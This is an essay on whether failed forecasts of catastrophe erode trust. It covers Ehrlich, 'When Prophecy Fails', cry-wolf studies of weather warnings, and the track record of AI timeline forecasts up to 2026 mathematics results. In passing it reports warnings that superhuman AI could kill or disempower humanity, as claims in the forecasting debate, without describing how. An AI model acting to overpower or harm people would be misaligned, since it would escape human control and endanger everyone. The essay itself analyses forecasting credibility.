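People on both sides of these debates have defended failed predictions in these ways. Resilience's *The Tierney-Simmons bet* blames an outside shock, arguing that Simmons was right about the direction of oil prices but that a recession held them down. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, when that year was the warmest on record. According to the environmental writer Donella Meadows, Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result didn't change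 his opinion. Philip Yam's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (Scientific American, 2010) comes close to calling Simmons's error the right mistake. Yam thought the odds of having reached peak oil might be low, but that the consequences of ignoring the risk would be huge.

Any of these defences can be true. Yam's is a sensible argument about policy, though Yam concedes that the forecast itself may have been wrong. The bad-luck defence is weaker than it sounds, because Bayes' rule already accounts for bad luck. Under the theory in the example above, the prediction had a 20% chance of failing, yet its failure still cut the theory's odds to 2/9 of their previous value.

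Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended their book in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009). They admitted that their scenarios had been badly off, especially in timing, and that they had underestimated the Green Revolution. But they stood by the book's message, and suggested that its most serious flaw may have been too much optimism, since they had not foreseen how severe some environmental dangers would become. They may be right about those dangers, but this defense replaces a forecast of famine within a decade with an environmental warning that has no deadline. Timing was central to the original argument, because Paul Ehrlich had treated India as already beyond saving.

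### The prophecy that was supposed to survive

A famous study seems to explain such stubbornness. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither flood nor saucers came, the believers kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their beliefs or behaviour to relieve the discomfort of a contradiction.

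*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date, through magazines, press releases and talks with local teenagers. It broke up soon afterwards. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

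The psychologists had also helped create the events they described. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that he no longer had doubts. It was only after this that she wrote the message saying God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The book presents that message as the believers' own way of coping. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the membership.

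Most later studies of other groups did not find the effect. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted did not happen, and a Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. Kelly also argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because the ones that collapsed are harder to find.

Kelly's evidence about the researchers' conduct is damning, but "recanted" is a strong word for what Martin did. She reinterpreted the rescue, and she and her closest followers went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had deepened, and that the study's flaws do less damage to dissonance theory than Kelly supposes. Belief in the specific prophecy ended quickly, but the wider belief in aliens survived. No special psychological mechanism is needed to explain this,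 because believing in aliens didn't depend on the flood predicted for December.

### Do past failures count against AI warnings?

Critics of AI warnings often cite Ehrlich. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superhuman AI will most likely kill everyone if anyone builds it. The article notes that both men predicted catastrophe and gained respectable followers, and concludes that Yudkowsky will turn out to be just as wrong.

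Ben Landau-Taylor argues more carefully in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that Western societies have had a steady appetite since the First World War for stories in which technology destroys civilisation. In his account, intellectuals show that some disaster is possible in principle, others argue more loosely that it is coming soon, and activists and film-makers drop the caveats. He lists fears of bombing between the wars, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter (a collapse of farming after smoke from burning cities blocks the sun), overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. None has destroyed civilisation. He concludes only that people should demand a complete argument before believing the next prophecy, and doesn't claim that AI is safe.

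The argument is a reason to expect the AI warning to fail only if such warnings nearly always fail and the AI warning resembles the ones that did. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and so is not neutral, had already disputed the first premise on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He points out that anyone can answer a list of fears that came to nothing with tobacco, leaded petrol or OxyContin, where people worried too little and too late. A critic who wanted to use the failures as a rule of thumb would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side argues the same way when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

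A critic could reply that tobacco never threatened civilisation, and that the proper reference class is warnings about things that would. Landau-Taylor's seven cases belong to that class, but several of them never failed a test. Nuclear winter and a world poisoned by fallout are predictions about what would follow a nuclear war, and nobody has fought the war that would test them. Rich countries cleaned up much of their pollution by law, as he says himself, so that disaster was partly averted. Global warming is still under way. That leaves the warnings about the bombing, overpopulation and exhausted resources.

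A prediction can fail even when the danger is real. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. European civilisation survived, but the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people by Landau-Taylor's estimate. A government that had ignored Baldwin because earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong would have made a terrible mistake.

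We can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate roughly how much a run of failed predictions should count. If we start with no idea of the success rate, then after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next prediction comes true is 1/(n + 2). Seven failures give 1/9, or 11%, and three give 1/5, or 20%. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the danger from AI, because the cases are few and unlike one another. But even an 11% chance of losing civilisation would be alarming, so the record of failed predictions cannot justify ignoring the warning about AI.

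A record of failed predictions of disaster is also weak evidence about whether AI will be transformative. Transformative AI need not kill anyone, so forecasts of it belong with other forecasts of technical progress.

Pessimists Archive asks a good question, borrowed from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich: how many years must pass without the world ending before a prophet admits that his reasoning was wrong? Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, according to Palladium, and his main claim is conditional. It would be wrong if somebody built superhuman AI by today's methods and humanity survived, so the passage of time alone can't refute it. He has occasionally been more specific, and Pessimists Archive quotes him as giving children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. If that means a 50% chance, and his critics thought the children almost certain to survive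 AI, then their arrival at school in 2027 and 2028 should halve the odds that his view of the timing is right. If forecasters publish a probability for each year, readers can repeat this calculation annually.

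## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Bayes' rule provides a way to calculate how much trust a forecaster should lose after a wrong prediction. Researchers have measured how much trust people actually lose, mostly by studying weather warnings.

A warning can be sensible and still turn out to be false. If the loss from taking shelter is a tenth of the loss from being caught unprepared, sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. When the chance is just above 10%, about nine warnings in ten will be false. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, point out that the villagers in Aesop's fable stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67%, though a rate as high as 90% might have been worth tolerating. A cry-wolf effect therefore does the most damage when the danger is rare and severe, because sensible warnings of such dangers usually turn out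 to be false.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, though the share varies by place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would lead to about as many deaths as the better warnings prevented.

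Deaths are a better measure than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some reason they did not control for.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to each county's record over the previous five years. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, but respondents guessed about 39%, and their guesses did not correlate with the real rate. The real rate also did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who pay attention to warnings also notice when nothing happens.

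These surveys make a large effect on behaviour unlikely. The published odds ratios and p-values imply that people in a county whose false-alarm record was one standard deviation worse could plausibly have had about 8% lower odds of taking protective action, but not much lower than that. However, the measure of false alarms is noisy because the average respondent's county had received only about thirteen warnings in five years. The surveys also rely on memory, and they could not include anyone who had ignored a warning and died.

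Other surveys had different results. Lim and colleagues describe a national survey of 804 people, published by Trainor and colleagues in 2015, which found that people took less protective action in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. Yet those respondents didn't know their county's ratio either. They may have responded to the false alarms without knowing the ratio, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service and made people less willing to act on its next warning. The evidence on tornadoes is therefore mixed, and the surveys with the better samples don't resolve the question.

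After false alarms about hurricanes, people can keep responding to the danger while losing interest in what officials say about it. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reported that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so the first false alarm clearly hadn't made the second order useless. But Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect. About three-quarters of residents did the same thing both times.

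Asked about the next hurricane, 21% of residents said they would stay. Of those, 81% had stayed for both storms, and only a few blamed the false alarms. Nearly half of all residents said their decision would depend on circumstances such as the storm's strength and path, but fewer than 2% of them mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. About 15–18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, and 6–8% named the governor's office. Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role in decisions to evacuate, but that officials had lost much of their credibility. The loss of credibility is less certain, because nobody had asked these residents about the governor before Bertha.

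### Stating the odds

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, controlled how many false alarms people received, which researchers can't do in the field. They had students play the manager of a road-maintenance company. On each simulated night, the student could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting. Some students also saw the probability of frost.

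Students made worse decisions when false alarms were very frequent, and also when they were very rare, because advice that seldom raises a false alarm will miss some frosts. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice. Lim and colleagues list this experiment as strong evidence against a cry-wolf effect. That overstates the result, because between 53% and 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, depending on the group, so no student used a system whose recommendations to salt were usually right. Adding the probability of frost improved both the students' decisions and their willingness to follow the advice, and worked better than adjusting the number of false alarms.

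In an earlier version of the task, however, students who saw a chance of frost of around 20%, just high enough to justify salting, salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A small stated probability can reassure people even when the possible loss makes it worth acting on, which is a problem for anyone who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probability forecasts with flat advice in a game played for money. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss averaged 50%, so when protection cost 75 tokens, it made sense to go without it unless the forecast put the chance above 75%. The table shows how often students made the right choice at that price.

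| What the student saw | Bought protection when the forecast called for it | Went without when the forecast called for that |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Advice without probabilities worked slightly better when it told people to carry on as usual, but advice with probabilities worked much better when people had to break a habit. Bolton and Katok attribute this difference to the cry-wolf effect. In their statistical model, ten earlier wrong forecasts reduced students' odds of following the next advice to change course by about 60% if they saw only advice, and by about 40% if they also saw probabilities. Practice had the opposite effect, so compliance did not collapse. In a second study, they explained to students how the computer worked out its advice, and found little evidence that this explanation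 could replace the probability.

This is probably because advice to buy protection seems wrong when no loss follows, whereas "an 80% chance" allows for that outcome. But people who saw probabilities still lost some trust when the likelier outcome failed to occur. Many readers would react the same way to an AI forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance if it then did not happen.

Laboratory results on other kinds of alarm are as mixed as those on tornadoes. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people obeyed a collision warning less when it often sounded without any danger, and others in which the false-alarm rate made hardly any difference. In one of these studies, an unreliable alarm helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore it kept watching the road and were less affected when it failed to sound.

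### What AI warnings change

Experiments on AI messages have mostly tested whether a warning has any effect at all. Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each person read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines.

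The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant difference. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

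This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a ministry has limited staff. The critics object mainly to how institutions spend their time, which a survey of individuals can't test.

Predicting that human-level AI will arrive sooner seems to add little to people's concern. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told separate groups of Americans that it might arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. According to ScienceBlog, 2,440 people took part. Any of the dates raised concern about losing jobs to machines, but the earlier dates generally raised it no more than the later ones. None of the dates changed support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry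 About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release, says that shorter timelines made people slightly more worried, but that is true of some of the questions at most. On at least one, the group given 2060 worried most. People may not have believed the early dates. If so, a forecaster who shortens a timeline to create urgency could reduce it instead.

Another possible reason is that many people already expect the worst for jobs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI and employment, substantial demand for government action and little factual knowledge. They also note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in these countries. A new date may have little effect on someone who is already worried and wants the government to act.

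The subject of a warning appears to matter more than its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. This fits Schiff's finding that public discussion of AI reached Congress when it concerned the economy. But the test was designed to find messages that would create demand for regulation, and campaigners who use these messages may win public support for job protection and very little for the safety rules they wanted.

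None of these experiments measured whether people who had been told that an earlier AI forecast failed believed the next one, so the cry-wolf effect for AI timelines remains untested. Researchers could start with Menon and Zhang's participants. One group read in 2024 that human-level AI might arrive by 2026, and researchers could now ask them whether they believe a forecast for 2030.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

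The worry about false alarms began inside the AI safety movement. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians took it up quickly, and some people who shared the concern thought this had happened too soon. If dangerous AI was still ten or twenty years away, they argued, then by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some familiar harms, but nothing close to extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look foolish, as believers in *The Limits to Growth* had, and would be hardest to persuade just as the danger became acute.

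Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so nobody would conclude that the alarm had been unfounded. The sceptics answered that impressive products people enjoy using could look like proof that the fears were misplaced. AI has kept doing impressive things so far, but the sceptics could still be right if the public experiences the benefits before the dangers.

By late 2024 critics were saying that false alarms had already damaged the forecasters' credibility. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a conference that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end. To judge this charge, we need to know whether advocates predicted disasters by dates that have now passed.

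The best-known warnings of 2023 did not predict an imminent catastrophe. The extinction statement gives no date. Neither the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models nor Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* demanding a much longer halt claimed that the systems of the day were about to cause one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that year that AI smarter than people might be five to twenty years away, which means between 2028 and 2043. When a supporter of the movement asked on Twitter for dated predictions of catastrophe that had already failed, nobody produced a clear example. This is only modest evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. Yudkowsky's remark about children conceived in 2022 comes closest to a dated prediction, and it can't be checked for another year or two.

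The request did turn up some warnings that now look excessive. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models trained with 10²³ or more arithmetic operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and no catastrophe followed.

Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster because, by the reasoning about shelter above, a precaution can be sensible even if the danger it guards against is unlikely. The public doesn't always make this distinction, and advocates can't expect it to if they present disaster as the likely result of going without the precaution. A threshold that existing models have already crossed harmlessly also gives critics an easy example of a false alarm.

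The charge is mostly false if it means that the movement's leading figures named dates and missed them, but it has more merit as a complaint about the general impression they gave. Short timelines spread more widely than long ones because they are more surprising, so casual followers of the subject will hear more about 2027 than about 2040. Many people also treat a 10% chance of disaster as either negligible or nearly certain. A public that heard "soon" could therefore feel misled even though no prominent advocate had made a prediction that proved false.

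Advocates disagree about whether forecasters should stress their uncertainty. One who thinks they should says that critics may fairly accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI able to disempower humanity has not arrived by about 2035. Others think that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message is hedged, and that overconfidence damages credibility mainly among technical people. Bolton and Katok's results count against this second view, at least in a game, because students were much readier to abandon a habit when they saw a probability than when they received a plain instruction. But those students were responding to chances above 75%. The road-salting result suggests that a bare figure of 10% or 20% might have less effect than the forecaster hopes.

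### From storms to endpoint claims

A tornado warning covers a small area for less than an hour, and people know by evening whether it was right. An endpoint claim may take decades to test, and even then people may disagree about the result. The laboratory studies resemble endpoint claims even less, because participants learned the outcome after every decision and could work out over dozens of rounds how far to trust the forecast.

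Nobody will learn an AI forecaster's reliability that way. Even after a dozen tornado warnings, people in the Southeast had no idea how often the warnings were false. AI forecasts offer far fewer cases, so people will probably judge a forecaster by reputation, political loyalty or comparison with somebody like Ehrlich. One forecaster's miss may also count against all the others, whereas tornado warnings come from a single agency with its own record.

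The damage from a false alarm also depends on who gains by publicizing it. Few people have a reason to persuade the public that a tornado warning was false, but AI companies facing regulation would gain a great deal from persuading officials that a safety warning was, and they can afford to keep reminding them. A missed AI deadline could therefore damage credibility more than a false tornado warning, even if people's natural reaction to it were milder.

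There is also no good evidence on how officials respond to false alarms, although they matter most for policy. The studies above tested students, householders and survey volunteers. An official has staff who can check a forecaster's record, but also suffers more public embarrassment for believing a false alarm. The history of older endpoint claims suggests that officials forget or forgive false alarms quite easily. Carter warned in 1977 that oil was running out, and members of Congress were ready to listen to the same warning in 2005. Population programmes continued after the predicted famines did not happen.

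Volcanoes are a closer comparison than storms, because eruptions are rare and evacuations can last for months. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean, which later assessments judged justified although the feared eruption never came. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of authorities who failed to warn people before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan. These are only a few cases, and people living under a restless volcano can see the reason for the alarm. An AI forecaster who misses a date while the systems are still visibly improving could point to similar evidence, but Ehrlich could not in the 1970s, because India's harvests were growing.

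## How AI forecasts have fared since the 1950s

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for nearly seventy years. The best-known early forecasts set dates that were far too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often expected too little progress than too much.

### The first forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk in 1958. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

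Muehlhauser (2016) read many of these forecasts in their original context to see whether today's AI forecasters should correct for them. He thinks chess may partly explain the optimism. Some early researchers believed that the same principles lay behind great chess and all other intelligent behaviour, so a machine that mastered chess would be close to mastering the rest. Many also expected to find out within a few years how people think. Computers eventually won at chess by searching millions of positions a second, a method that was little help with tasks such as reading a newspaper.

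In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. People often date this line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding passage is more cautious. In it, Simon expected employers to give machines the jobs where machines had the greatest advantage, and to keep people for rough physical work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving. He was still wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

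In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so some time between 1972 and 1989. He expected such machines to design better machines, and in 1962 he predicted this "explosion" for 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual task, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good deserves some credit for stating ranges and revising them, although the ranges were too narrow.

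Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years. Critics prefer to quote this more extreme forecast, but it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He denied having said it, and the reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and described abilities it never had.

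Most of his colleagues were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022.

### Did failed forecasts cause the funding cuts?

The US government spent heavily on machine translation in the 1950s and early 1960s, mainly to read Russian science. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. It also found that human translators were faster, more accurate and cheaper. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation.

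Britain followed in 1973, after the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council. He argued that programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively with the problem's size. The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Missed deadlines can't explain much of this. By 1973 only Simon's ten-year forecast had expired. His twenty-year forecast ran until 1980, Good's latest date was 1994, and the generation Minsky had allowed for his forecast had barely begun. ALPAC and Lighthill judged what existing programs could do, and ALPAC could compare the cost of machine translation with that of human translators.

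Some cuts to AI funding had causes unrelated to forecasts. DARPA, the US military research agency, also reduced its AI funding in the early 1970s, after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency to favour research with a military purpose. Funding for neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI systems, had dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple versions could not perform certain tasks.

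Weak results directly caused the funding cuts to British AI research and machine translation, but people judged those results against researchers' early promises. Lighthill complained that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. This early optimism probably made the results look worse than they were.

The cuts were also less widespread and shorter-lived than people often suppose. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Much of the excitement concerned expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One of them, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. When Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, the United States set up a research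 consortium in response, and Britain restored much of its funding two years later. Governments returned because of foreign competition and a product that saved money, even though the old forecasts had not come true.

Researchers remembered the failures for longer than governments did. After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI arriving within decades, and Muehlhauser found no survey of their views conducted between 1972 and 2005. A government that wanted a considered forecast during those thirty years would have struggled to find anyone willing to give one.

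### Whether experts do better

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and could not tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. Both groups most often put it 15 to 25 years away. This similarity is a reason to distrust the experts, but it doesn't prove them wrong, since many of the predicted dates had yet to arrive. Such collections also draw on few circles of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or people interviewed by a single blogger.

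A joke known as Platt's law holds that forecasters always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired. A forecaster who reasons this way is choosing a wait that sounds respectable rather than estimating when transformative AI will arrive.

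Two large surveys suggest that many AI researchers do something similar. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In their report, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her colleagues argued that the answers were worth taking seriously because long-run technical progress is often regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and because averaging many people's forecasts removes some of their errors. At first the results supported this argument. When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue.

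Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. This time AI reached nine milestones early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% confidence range. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, so respondents had partly kept it the same number of years away even as the technology advanced. They expected an AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though one had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

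The wording of a question could also change the answer by decades. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061, but for machines that outperform people in every occupation it was 2138. The 77-year gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view.

### Forecasts that were too slow

At first, professional forecasters did no better than the researchers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. One was MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model had scored about 7% on it that January. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. Steinhardt's own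 forecast had been even lower.

A larger test followed in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months, in teams that discussed their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
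|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

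The experts may also have done better because they were enthusiasts. In the same tournament, specialists overestimated clean technology by more than the superforecasters did. They expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

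Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's answers to a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. The respondents were unusually bullish, since half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey ran | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
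| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 matches a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
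| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents whose FrontierMath forecasts looked accurate had already seen a large part of the year's unexpected progress. FrontierMath consists of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, with answers that a computer can check. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 model reached 24% while people were still answering. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this result alone exceeded the median forecast made before it.

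The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and the survey's out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. Revenue grew nearly fivefold from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, whereas the bolder respondents assumed it would triple, which would have given only $19 billion.

### The forecast of 2054

The largest error was about mathematics. In another survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem. The question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems.

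On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI had reached this point in about two years, while the median researcher had expected it to take thirty.

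Alpöge guided Claude for months, which matters if the survey meant AI working alone. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Expert guidance was therefore not essential to solving open problems in general.

Researchers whose median forecast was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. Other forecasts indicate how surprised a well-informed person should have been. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that a standing panel of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the advance, and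 the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd says he expected a wider gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its ability to make new discoveries, but some gap remains. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) infers from FrontierMath scores that AI can solve nine in ten well-defined research problems. It also reports that by the autumn AI had solved ten of the 49 problems on a separate list of unsolved ones, five of them with human help. One of the ten counts as a breakthrough on the list's own scale, so the gap did not prevent important work.

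### Todd's scores

Todd ranks company leaders as the most accurate forecasters, and superforecasters and the public as the least, using FrontierMath and several other measures, including annualised revenue and METR time horizons. Annualised revenue is the income a company would receive in a year at its current rate. A METR time horizon, named after the organisation that measures it, is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, here 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the AI takes.

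| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
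| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the new pace would partly fade. He also thought in percentage points instead of doublings. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 12% two and a half years after the 2% score, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but by then the first forecaster's predictions will have been far too low for a year.

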